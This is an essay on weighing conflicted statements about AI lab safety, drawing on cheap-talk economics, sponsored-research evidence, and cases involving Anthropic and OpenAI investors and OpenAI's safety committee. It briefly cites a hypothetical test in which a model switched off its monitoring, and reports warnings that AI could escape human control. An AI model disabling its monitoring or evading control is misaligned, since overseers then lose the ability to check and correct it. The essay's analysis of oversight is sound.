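A listener can't simply subtract a known bias, because the speaker can anticipate the correction. If an investor wants people to think a model is 5 points safer than it is, listeners might knock 5 points off whatever the investor says. But an investor who expects this will add 10 points, and listeners who expect that will subtract 10. As each side keeps adjusting to the other, listeners can no longer learn anything from the exact numbers.

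In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) model a sender who knows something that a receiver does not, and a receiver whose action affects them both. The sender can say anything without penalty, and the receiver cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel prove that the sender will in effect reveal only a range in which the true value lies. The closer the two parties' interests, the more the receiver can learn from the messages.

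In the usual textbook version of the model, every safety score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between what the listener believes and what that side would like the listener to believe. If the investor wants the listener to believe a score 5 points too high, the investor can credibly send at most three messages, equivalent to "bad" (0 to 13), "fair" (13 to 47) and "good" (47 to 100). With a 20-point gap, there are at most two, "below 10" and "above 10". With a gap of 25 points or more, the listener learns nothing from the investor's statement.

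An investor reports the true range because claiming the next one up would overshoot. An investor who has seen a score of 10 wants the listener to believe it is 15. Saying "bad" leads the listener to guess about 7, and saying "fair" leads to a guess of 30, which is further from 15, so the investor says "bad". The lowest range is also the narrowest, so bad news from an investor is more precise than good news.

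According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a speaker can reveal everything when their interests match the listener's completely, but talk is worthless when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Investors in AI companies fall in between, because they share the public's interest in avoiding an accident that would ruin the company but usually want people to be less worried than the facts warrant. The model predicts that speakers in this position will use broad terms, as investors often do. "They're serious people" is the safest kind of praise in law, and it is also about as much as a listener should believe without a way of checking. Vagueness does not show that an investor is hiding something, because listeners have no more reason to believe an exact figure from an honest investor than from a dishonest one.

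The result assumes that people can lie freely and that no one can check what they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two extremes in economists' models, one in which people can lie freely and another in which they can withhold facts but not lie, with many possibilities between them. People are less free to lie when others can test their statements. For example, "The model switched off its monitoring in 4 of 50 trials" is believable from almost anyone if the company publishes the trials.

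A claim is also more credible if the investor backs it with money, but only if doing so would cost more if the claim were false. An investor who promises to cover customers' losses if the safeguards fail expects to pay little if the safeguards work and a lot if they don't. An advertising campaign costs an honest investor and a dishonest one the same, so it isn't evidence that the safeguards work. Buying more shares shows that the investor expects the company to prosper, but a company can prosper for years with poor safeguards.

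### What happens in medicine

Medicine has decades of evidence on how money affects what experts report. The largest summary is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices according to who paid for them. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* counts more than 8,000 underlying trials.

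Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the evidence on whether products worked as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often. There was too little data on side effects to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

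The usual checks of a study's rigour did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did as well as others on most of them and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. The bias must have come from something else, perhaps the choice of what to compare the product with or which results to publish. Part of the gap may also be innocent, since companies presumably prefer to fund trials of products they expect to succeed.

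The figure of 1.27 compares two kinds of sponsor, whereas a likelihood ratio compares what one speaker would say in two different situations, so converting one into the other takes some assumptions. Suppose that half of all drugs work, and that independent trials favour 80 percent of the drugs that work and 20 percent of those that don't. In the worst case, all the extra favourable results in sponsored trials come from drugs that don't work, which would raise that 20 percent to about 47 and lower the likelihood ratio from 4 to 1.7. A favourable sponsored trial would then be weaker evidence but still useful, raising a doctor's confidence in the drug from 50 percent to 63, compared with 80 for an independent trial.

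Some sponsored research has been close to worthless as reassurance. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes a review of studies on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable result, while 7 of the 19 others did. With so few studies the exact rates mean little, but if a sponsor's studies never report unfavourable results, readers learn nothing when the next one doesn't either. More recently, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that the results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of the trials that industry funded alone and 80 percent of those it funded jointly with others.

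### What happens in finance

Banks that take companies public also employ analysts who advise clients on which shares to buy. The bank that leads the sale, called the lead underwriter, has examined the company closely, but it also earns fees from the company and hopes to earn more. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) tested whether the bank's inside knowledge outweighed its conflict of interest.

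In "Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations" (1999), Roni Michaely and Kent Womack followed 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. They found 214 recommendations to buy within a year of the offering, 112 from the lead underwriters' analysts and 102 from analysts at other firms. Over the next year, the underwriters' picks did 5.3 percentage points worse on average than companies of similar size, while the other picks did 13.1 points better. These averages make the underwriters' analysts look wrong more often than they were. About 41 percent of their picks beat comparable companies, against 51 percent of the others'.

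Lack of skill does not explain the gap, because 12 of the 14 largest underwriters did better when they recommended companies that other banks had taken public. The timing also looks suspicious, because stocks had typically been falling in the 30 days before their underwriters recommended them, whereas stocks that other analysts recommended had been rising. Traders did not allow for enough of this bias, though they seem to have allowed for some. Prices rose by 2.7 percent around an underwriter's recommendation and 4.4 percent around anyone else's, but the statistical evidence for that difference was weak.

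Michaely and Womack also tested whether the underwriter's recommendation added information for someone who already knew whether an outside analyst had recommended the stock. They found no reliable link between the underwriter's recommendation and returns over two years, so its likelihood ratio in that setting was close to 1.

The analysts may have been sincere. A bank may win a company's business because it honestly thinks more highly of the company than other banks do, just as an investor may buy shares in the AI lab that seems most careful. Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals whether the analysts' optimism was honest or came from a strategic conflict of interest, and 23 chose the conflict. These opinions prove little, although 10 of the 13 investment bankers in the group chose the conflict even though it made their own profession look worse. The cause hardly matters to a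 listener, who learns nothing from optimism that never varies with the facts, even if it is sincere.

*Conflict or Credibility* argues instead that conflicted research was useful, because favourable reports from an underwriter's analyst credibly signalled good inside information that was too risky to put in a prospectus, given liability under the Securities Act. This is possible in principle, but it is hard to reconcile with the evidence that underwriters' analysts made worse picks than other analysts.

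*Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) points out that an analyst's firm may also want business from companies that are not yet clients, so a list of existing ties misses some of the pressure on the analyst. A venture fund that wants a place in a laboratory's next funding round faces the same pressure, even if it owns none of the laboratory's shares.

### When listeners discount too much

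Listeners can also overcorrect. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published an experiment with 269 American specialists in internal medicine, out of 503 invited. According to NEJM Clinician, each doctor read summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The researchers randomly varied each trial's rigor and whether the summary named no funder, the National Institutes of Health or a drug company with financial ties to the lead author.

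The doctors were good at telling strong trials from weak ones. But when a drug company had funded a trial, even a large, well-designed one, they considered it less rigorous, trusted its results less and were less willing to prescribe the drug. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), this worried Kesselheim's team, who thought doctors should judge a trial mainly by how well it was run, not by who funded it.

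*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a reply on the website of the same medical journal, NEJM, defended the doctors. A trial can be large, randomised and blinded and still mislead because the company compared its drug with a weak rival, switched the main outcome or never published an earlier failure. None of this would show in a summary. The Cochrane review's finding that ordinary checks of rigour miss the bias supports this defence.

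A reader may reasonably trust a sponsored trial less because of what the summary leaves out. But the doctors also rated the methods themselves lower, and who paid for a trial does not change whether it was randomised. Someone who dismisses a published, repeatable test of an AI model because a shareholder cited it makes the same mistake.

Listeners also don't always discount what an interested person says. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, gave Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial. Naming a company as the funder made almost no difference to how credible the psychiatrists found it, even though they agreed strongly that drug companies can influence results. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, also found no large effect among 354 French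 general practitioners who read summaries of real trials, though their experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. People may know that money biases research in general and still not apply that knowledge to the study they are reading.

### How far this carries over to AI investors

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared what AI investors said about safety with what later emerged. The closest research counts financial ties without measuring their effects. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on how computers process language and found that 28 percent had at least one author from industry, rising to more than a third in 2024. They did not test whether those papers' findings favoured the authors' employers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded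 work increasingly cites other industry-funded work, which suggests that this research is insular, but it did not assess whether the work is accurate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and grouped them by job, so its results cannot separate those who owned shares from those who did not.

Evidence from other fields is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size. A company's own safety tests resemble sponsored drug trials, because the company chooses what to test and what to publish. An investor who vouches for the company is more like an underwriter's analyst, who has privileged access but whose firm profits when others think well of the company. In Michaely and Womack's data, the analysts' access did not make up for their conflict of interest.

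The bias could be worse in AI than among analysts because the largest investors have billions of dollars at stake. Their claims may also be harder to check. Anyone could compare an analyst's picks with the market a year later, but nobody may ever learn whether a laboratory's safeguards were as good as an investor said. The bias could also be milder, since analysts had to recommend something, while an investor with doubts can say nothing, and some people invested in AI companies because they were worried about safety. Nobody has measured any of these effects.

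Someone who distrusted an underwriter's analyst in 1991 could often listen to an independent one. But everyone who has seen an unreleased AI model's test results may have a tie to the company. This difference is a reason not to discount their statements too heavily, because a listener who ignores them all is left with their original guess.

### Questions to ask of a statement

The following questions help a listener estimate a likelihood ratio, even without putting numbers on it. They work best in this order, because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary.

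1. What kind of claim is it? It may be a fact about a test, a report that the company kept a commitment, a forecast or a judgement of character. If a statement mixes these, take it apart and weigh each piece separately. With a forecast, the argument usually matters more than who makes it.
2. What access did the speaker have? They may have read the full test report or only sat in a meeting. A speaker who had no access to the relevant facts is giving an outsider's opinion, however large their stake.
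3. Which interest does the speaker have, and which way does it push this statement? Imagine that the claim is false and ask whether this person would have made it anyway.
4. Was the speaker free to say something else? If a contract, a pending deal or a lawyer's advice would have kept bad news back, its absence means little.
5. Can anyone check the claim, and has anyone done so? If an independent person has confirmed it, the speaker's interest hardly matters any more.

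If the answer to the last question is that an auditor has checked the claim, how much weight that deserves depends on the level of the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level.

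Suppose a venture investor who observes a laboratory's board says on a podcast, "I've seen how they test their models, and nobody is more careful." This should barely change a listener's mind. The investor has seen one company's board papers and probably none of its rivals', so the comparison isn't based on inside knowledge. The investor also stands to gain financially if listeners believe the statement, the observer contract would have barred them from reporting a specific failed test, and "careful" is too vague to check.

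Suppose the same investor says instead, "They released the March model without the outside review they had promised." This claim is about a commitment, and the investor would probably have heard about the review. Saying this lowers the value of the investor's own shares and may break a contract. A reporter can also check the claim by calling the reviewer.

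## Investors who warn and investors who reassure

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both backed Anthropic in 2021, its first year, and now say in public that AI is moving too fast. Other investors in frontier AI companies have said that the companies are in good hands, or that talk of catastrophe is overblown. The same questions about conflicts of interest apply to both groups, whichever one the reader agrees with.

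### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, based on an interview in April 2023, traces his worry about AI to a four-hour conversation in March 2009 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could wipe out humanity. Tallinn later co-founded two organisations that work on such dangers, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute. He also invested in AI companies, and was an early backer and a director of DeepMind, the British laboratory that Google bought in 2014.

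He told Semafor that his aim as an investor was to "displace money that doesn't care". A promising AI company will take money from somebody, and he hoped an investor who worried about safety could steer it in a safer direction.

Anthropic was the biggest test of this idea. Accounts differ on who approached whom. Semafor reports that Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard that Dario Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) says Amodei approached Tallinn in early 2021 while looking for investors. Either way, Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, worth $124 million. He welcomed a laboratory that put safety first, but even then he worried that creating another competitor was also "proliferation" and might speed up the race.

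By 2023 he had concluded that "Plan A failed". He said the laboratories were worried in private but tried in public to avoid any step that would address the worry. He was disappointed that Anthropic and the others had not signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

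The sums involved help explain why the plan failed. Google had recently put $300 million into Anthropic, more than twice Tallinn's whole round. The private sale in November 2026 raised about 210 times as much as his round. Investors who care about safety can displace other money only while a company is small enough for them to fund. A careful early investor also has little say once a larger company buys the laboratory, as had already happened with DeepMind.

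Tallinn has since defended the investment to critics who ask why anyone afraid of AI would fund it. He says his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that well-known founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have existed without him, and that he can give away more if he is richer. He concedes that the criticism is fair when considering what everyone in his position should do, not just his own choice.

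Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also worries about AI, had a chance to invest in Anthropic and declined. He did not want to signal approval of its plans, and he feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn says the first reason made him hesitate too. He argues that Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere, which answers the complaint that he sped up AI. But Dai's second worry remains, because owning shares can bias an investor's judgement even if the company never needed that investor's money.

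In December 2026 Tallinn went further than he had in 2023. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told the BBC he expected "extinction in the next few years" if AI is not kept under human control. He said that AI is now helping to build more AI and that "that process needs to stop". He wanted a moratorium on training new models, during which people could keep using existing ones. *Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity* (The News International, 2026) reports that he thought governments had become more aware of the danger but were "still like nowhere".

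His forecast is conditional, and he doesn't say how likely the condition is to be met. News reports can lose such details. The News International wrote "the next five years" in a subheading, but the phrase in the interview was "the next few years".

Forbes estimated Tallinn's fortune at more than $20 billion after Anthropic's listing. If nearly all of it is Anthropic stock, a 5 percent fall in the share price would cost him about $1 billion.

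Tallinn may know less about Anthropic's models than his stake suggests. He did not take a seat on its board in 2021, but argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy whom he trusted to represent his worries. Muehlhauser served as a director until 2024. *Jaan Tallinn*, an official biography published by SCAI, a Singaporean government conference on AI, calls him a "former investor director" of DeepMind and lists no position at Anthropic. The biography is short and may leave things out, but without evidence that he was an observer, listeners should treat his warning as that of a well-connected shareholder and not assume that he has read Anthropic's board papers.

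### Dustin Moskovitz

Moskovitz had better access as an observer on Anthropic's board, and his warning was milder. He called for every frontier company to slow down but did not predict extinction within a few years.

Moskovitz has also moved his Anthropic stake to a nonprofit. Bass (2026), a hostile critic who wants Congress to investigate Anthropic, identifies the nonprofit as Good Ventures Foundation, through which Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, do much of their giving. By Bass's figures, the stake was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and it makes up most of the foundation's portfolio.

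A donor cannot take such shares back and spend them on himself, so the transfer removes much of the personal reason to talk up the price. It also weakens the case for treating Moskovitz's warning as a sacrifice, because a fall in Anthropic's share price would leave his foundation with less to give away but would not make him poorer.

Bass thinks the foundation has an interest in raising alarm about AI. He argues that it funds groups whose warnings generate excitement about Anthropic's models and support for rules that would favour the company. In his account, this raises the share price, which gives the foundation more to spend on warnings. If he is right, alarm would rise with the share price regardless of the real danger.

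The argument is partly plausible, since a foundation with most of its money in one company has a reason to want that company to do well, as the OpenAI Foundation does. But Moskovitz and Tuna were funding work on the dangers of AI years before Anthropic existed, which counts against the idea that owning the stock caused their alarm. The argument also depends on warnings raising the share price. Some may, but Moskovitz proposed that all frontier companies, including Anthropic, slow down. By Rijo's account, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At the offer price, investors valued it at about $1.1 trillion, more than 30 times a year's revenue at that rate. They were paying mostly for growth, which a slowdown would threaten.

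Charities that own Anthropic's stock may not control the votes attached to it. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among the contracts that Anthropic filed with its prospectus. They let Amodei vote the shares of two charitable stockholders, who cannot take the votes back. If Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, were one of the two, it could not vote its shares for the slowdown he wants and could only try persuasion or sell. The charities' financial interest would be the same, because they still gain when the share price rises and lose when it falls. But the proxies make it harder to argue that such charities run Anthropic, since its chief executive can vote their shares.

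### A grant that came with a board seat

Moskovitz and Tuna had already funded a grant that came with a seat on a frontier laboratory's board but no shares. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which they fund, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as a full director and, with one other director, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant rested mainly on this partnership, because OpenAI already had large pledges from other donors.

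The announcement disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two of OpenAI's researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. She later worked at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, where she is president. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 and now works at Anthropic. He has said that he has a financial interest in both companies through his wife. Christiano is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation.

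In 2017, a listener who asked only about shares would have found no conflict of interest for Karnofsky. But if he had praised OpenAI's safety work, he would have been praising people he lived with and a project he had just advised a donor to spend $30 million on. Both ties are reasons for caution, although they also helped him know the people and their work so well. The disclosure let readers weigh these ties, but far fewer people could have predicted that the same friendships would connect him to a competitor four years later.

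The grant is also evidence that Moskovitz and his advisers took the risk from advanced AI seriously before any of them could have owned a share in Anthropic.

### Why a costly warning might deserve extra belief

Tallinn and Moskovitz are often quoted as if their investments made their warnings more credible. The reasoning is that they would not say such things about their own investment unless they were true. It depends on five premises:

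1. If people believed the warning, the speaker would lose something.
2. The speaker knows this and cares about the loss.
3. The speaker gains nothing from the warning that makes up for it.
4. People in that position seldom give a warning they do not believe.
5. The speaker knows enough about the subject for a sincere belief to be good evidence.

The first four are evidence only that the speaker is sincere. The fifth, which is easy to forget, is also needed to conclude that the warning is true. A shareholder who sold everything because a fortune-teller predicted a disaster would be sincere, but the sale would be no reason to believe the prediction.

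American courts use a version of this argument. They normally refuse to hear what somebody said outside court if that person does not testify. Federal rules make an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In 1994 the Supreme Court limited the exception in *Williamson v. United States*. Police had stopped a man with cocaine in his car, and he admitted carrying it but said it belonged to someone else. The court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that damage the speaker, because mixing in damaging truth is an effective way to make a lie believable.

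The same distinction helps in judging what investors say. When an investor says, "AI could kill us all, and our company is the most careful one building it," the first claim may hurt the company and the second helps sell its products. The investor's willingness to make the first claim does not make the second more credible.

**The loss may be unlikely.** An investor loses money only if people act on the warning, so a warning that is unlikely to have any effect carries a small expected loss, however large the stake. Tallinn has been warning about AI for well over a decade, and people who trade Anthropic's shares presumably know this. If there is a 1 percent chance that an interview causes the 5 percent fall that would cost him $1 billion, his expected loss from giving it is $10 million, or one two-thousandth of his fortune.

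**A billionaire may not care about losing money.** Tallinn would still have $19 billion after losing $1 billion, and his daily life would not change. He does have some reason to mind, because he plans to spend much of the money on causes he believes in and has said that shares he could not sell were limiting his giving. The listing should eventually make those shares easier to sell, so their price matters more to him now than it did in 2023. But if the objection is right, it applies to reassurance too. He would hardly notice gaining $1 billion either, so there would be little reason to discount what he says in Anthropic's favour because of his stake.

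**An investor's warnings about AI can also advertise it.** Dina notes that the BBC included this objection in its report on Tallinn's interview. The objection has less force against his wish to stop companies from training new models, because an investor who cared only about hype could get most of the benefit by marvelling at the models without asking any government to intervene. It has more force against his claim that AI is helping to build more AI at an exponential rate, because an investor could hear that as a reason to buy.

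**Rules can protect companies that are already ahead.** The venture investor Chamath Palihapitiya made this charge against Amodei in September 2026. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026), he read Amodei's call for a slowdown as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. As an investor, Palihapitiya also has interests in how AI is regulated, but his argument does not depend on them.

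How well the charge fits depends on the rule. A large laboratory can afford an expensive licence more easily than a start-up can. But in 2023 Tallinn wanted governments to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a new model, which would bind the largest companies first and might never affect a small one. It is less clear whether the moratorium he proposed in 2026 would benefit Anthropic. The company could keep selling its existing models while no competitor could train a better one, and it would save the cost of training. But it would still have to pay Google and Amazon for the computing capacity it has promised to buy, and its share price is based on expectations of rapid growth. A permanent halt would probably hurt its owners badly, but a six-month halt that bound everyone might cost them little, and could even help them if Anthropic was ahead when it began.

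**A reputation for caring about safety is also an interest.** This is the most serious objection to Tallinn's case. He has co-founded two organisations that work on catastrophic risk and sits on the board of a third, the Center for AI Safety. If he announced that the danger had passed, he would be admitting that much of his giving had been a mistake, and he would disappoint many of the people he has worked with since 2009. He would gain money if people relaxed about AI, but he would lose standing by telling them to, so premise 3 is doubtful for him.

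He is still almost certainly sincere, since he held this belief for 12 years before he invested in Anthropic and has spent a fortune on it. But there is a limit to how much anyone can learn from hearing him repeat it. He would very probably have called for caution in December 2026 whether the past year's models had turned out slightly safer or slightly more dangerous than he expected, so his general warning has a likelihood ratio fairly close to 1. The change in his position since 2023 is more informative. He called for a six-month pause then, and now he calls for a moratorium with no stated end and says the danger is only years away.

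Moskovitz's reputation depends on AI risk too, but less, because he is also known for Facebook and for giving to global health. His access strengthens premise 5. But he did not say that anything he learned as an observer had changed his mind, so his worry may come entirely from what had persuaded him by 2017.

### What the warnings say about Anthropic

Both men were talking mainly about AI in general. They said much less about whether Anthropic in particular is safe, and some of that was favourable to the company.

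In 2023 Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic was "way more safety conscious" than any other lab he had seen, but added that it was still dealing with something dangerous and that he was not sure anyone should be. *Williamson* teaches listeners to divide a statement like this into parts. The first part promotes Anthropic, whose first large funding round Tallinn had led. The second part could have driven away its customers and investors.

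He had evidence for the praise. He pointed out that Anthropic could have released Claude much earlier but had waited, and Helen Toner and her co-authors reached a similar conclusion that year from public information. He could also compare Anthropic with DeepMind, where he had been a director, and with OpenAI, whose researchers he had met regularly and whose safety work he had offered to fund. Few people had seen as much of all three. But the comparison is more than three years old. In 2023 Anthropic was a small company with a single product line, and by November 2026 it had more than 5,000 employees and a stock market listing.

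Some people who once supported Anthropic have turned against it. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September over safety. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic was still trying to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and so create a "race to the top" on safety.

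Adler's remark needs the same scrutiny as Tallinn's praise. He used to work for a competitor, and he co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies and will matter more if people distrust the companies' own standards. He was reporting what other people believe, without saying how many or what they know. "Most likely to get everyone killed" could mean that Anthropic is careless, or only that it is ahead and will reach dangerous models first. The remark and Tallinn's view that Anthropic takes more care than its competitors could both be true, because a careful company with the most capable models may be more dangerous than a careless one with weaker models.

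Tallinn made one statement in December that went directly against Anthropic's commercial interest. According to Dina, he said the Trump administration had taken a step in the right direction when it stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. General alarm affects every laboratory, but here he approved of a decision that kept his own company's product off the market. It is hard to see how that could serve as advertising, except by suggesting that the model was very powerful, and it does not protect Anthropic from competitors. Listeners can infer that he does not trust Anthropic alone to decide what to release, but not that he knows of a particular fault in the model.

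In 2023 he complained about the gap between the laboratories' private worry and their public conduct. This may be the most useful thing he has said about them, Anthropic included. He had met their leaders for years, so he was well placed to know what they said in private, and the complaint was unflattering to companies he had funded. Outsiders could check the part about public conduct by looking at which proposals the laboratories supported or opposed, and Semafor noted that Anthropic had in fact supported the idea of government oversight.

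Moskovitz's statement is even weaker evidence of how Anthropic compares with its competitors. If every frontier company should slow down, Anthropic should too, but that gives readers who already thought it safer than OpenAI no reason to change their minds.

### Investors who reassure

Three investors in OpenAI have made well-known reassuring statements. In its July 2024 letter giving up its observer seat, Microsoft told OpenAI that it was "confident in the company's direction". Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, defended Sam Altman when the board fired him in November 2023. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly dismissed warnings of catastrophe.

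| Statement | Subject | Speaker's access | Effect on the speaker's wealth if people believed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, 2023: Anthropic is the most careful laboratory | One company | Met the leaders of several | Gain |
| Tallinn, 2026: stop training new models | All AI | No known board role at Anthropic | Probably a large loss |
| Moskovitz, 2026: everyone should slow down | All AI | Anthropic board observer | Little; his foundation would probably lose |
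| Microsoft, 2024: confident in OpenAI's direction | One company | Board observer and supplier | Gain |
| Khosla, 2023: the board was wrong to dismiss Altman | One company | Investor outside the board | Gain |
| Huang, 2025 and 2026: the warnings are exaggerated | All AI | Supplier to most laboratories | Large gain |

Microsoft had the best access of the three. Its observer had attended OpenAI's board, and its engineers worked with OpenAI's models. But "direction" could refer to safety, profits or the quality of the new board, and the rest of the letter was about the board. Two months earlier Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, had resigned and written publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Microsoft did not address his claim in the letter. Leike had worked directly on safety, though he joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning and then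 had a competitor's interest in criticizing OpenAI.

Microsoft would also almost certainly have expressed confidence whether or not it had any. It had invested about $13 billion, and admitting doubts in a letter about leaving the board would have damaged that investment. Its expression of confidence is therefore almost no evidence about safety.

Days after Altman's dismissal, Khosla defended him in The Information. He blamed the directors' attachment to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety, and argued that misapplying it could have set back the benefits of AI for the world. Khosla was not on the board and had not heard its discussions. He also had an immediate reason to want Altman back, because the dismissal had put in doubt a sale of employees' shares that OpenAI was preparing at a valuation of about $86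 billion.

The independent review later supported Khosla in part, finding that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. But it also undermines Khosla's explanation, since effective altruism was not the main cause if the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman. Khosla had known Altman for years and could vouch for his ability, but he knew much less about whether Altman had been candid with the directors, which was the issue they cited when they dismissed him.

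Huang's statements, like Tallinn's, are about AI in general. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and accused him of thinking AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. In a January 2026 podcast interview, he complained that pessimistic talk was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful.

Nvidia sells chips to most of the AI industry, so nobody has a larger financial interest in the debate over AI safety. When its chief executive, Jensen Huang, criticised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in June 2025, Nvidia had not yet invested in Anthropic, so the chip business is a better financial explanation for his opinion than the later investment. Supplying chips gives him little insight into whether a model is safe.

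Huang's financial interest is no reason to reject his argument. More spending could make AI safer, for example by paying for better tests and more reliable models. It could also pay for more capable models sooner, before anyone knows how to control them. Readers can examine the evidence on which effect is larger without trusting Huang. They can do the same with Tallinn's argument that AI systems which help to build their successors will escape human control. Some people who share Huang's general view don't sell chips. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for instance, argued in 2025 that AI will spread slowly and that societies can manage it much as they have managed earlier technologies. Readers who want to consider the case against alarm can start with their work.

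Investors who reassure are not necessarily insincere either. Tallinn suggests that many venture capitalists dismiss the danger partly because they are used to thinking that start-ups do good. Outside AI, he says, he can hardly remember anyone worrying that a new company would be bad for the world. He also mentions a financial motive, since investors find it harder to raise money if they are unsure whether the companies in their fund will do good or harm.

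If he is right, many investors would sincerely reassure the public whether a company was dangerous or safe, and Tallinn would sincerely warn the public in either case. Their usual statements therefore do little to help a reader tell a dangerous company from a safe one. A reader would learn more if one of them departed from his usual position, for example if Huang asked governments to limit the sale of his own chips on safety grounds, or if Tallinn examined a laboratory's safeguards and announced that the laboratory could safely train its next model.

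## Overseers without a financial stake

A person who owns no shares in an AI company can still lose something by criticising it. The company may have appointed them and may be able to remove them. Its staff may be friends or former colleagues. A contract may forbid them to disclose what they saw, and a tester who embarrasses the company may not be given access again.

An overseer's wish to keep access is easy to overlook, because access is also why the overseer is worth listening to. The independent reviewer in an earlier example approved only 20 percent of unsafe models, so a favourable verdict raised a listener's confidence from 70 percent to 91 percent. If the reviewer let doubtful cases pass for fear of losing access, and so approved 40 percent of unsafe models, the same verdict would raise the listener's confidence only to 84 percent. That is still a much larger increase than the investor's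 praise produced in that example, where confidence rose to 73 percent.

### Zico Kolter and OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's observer seats used to belong to investors. Since October 2025, OpenAI has also used them for oversight, under commitments it made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reports that Zico Kolter is the only person named in the California memorandum besides the attorney general. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

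Unlike a typical investor's observer, Kolter has "full observation rights", so the company must give him the safety information its directors receive. He can also take anything alarming to a committee that can stop a release, whereas an investor's observer can only report it to the investor.

Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, writes that the SSC has the final say over new models. This is right in that the committee can overrule the company's managers by delaying or halting a release. But the managers ordinarily decide whether to release a model, so the committee's power is useful only if someone tells it about a problem in time.

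In November 2025, Kolter was the only one of the committee's four members who was not also a director of the company. Altman had left the committee the year before. The other three had to put the mission first when they judged safety, but they also sat on the board that approved the company's commercial plans. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy nonprofit Encode and one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic about Kolter, particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. Without staff, Kolter, who also runs a university department, would have to rely on OpenAI's employees to explain the company's tests.

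The committee has told the public very little. In September 2024 OpenAI published general recommendations from the committee's 90-day review, such as better security and more work with outside organisations. The committee does not appear to have published a decision on any model. When O'Brien asked Kolter whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally asked for a delay.

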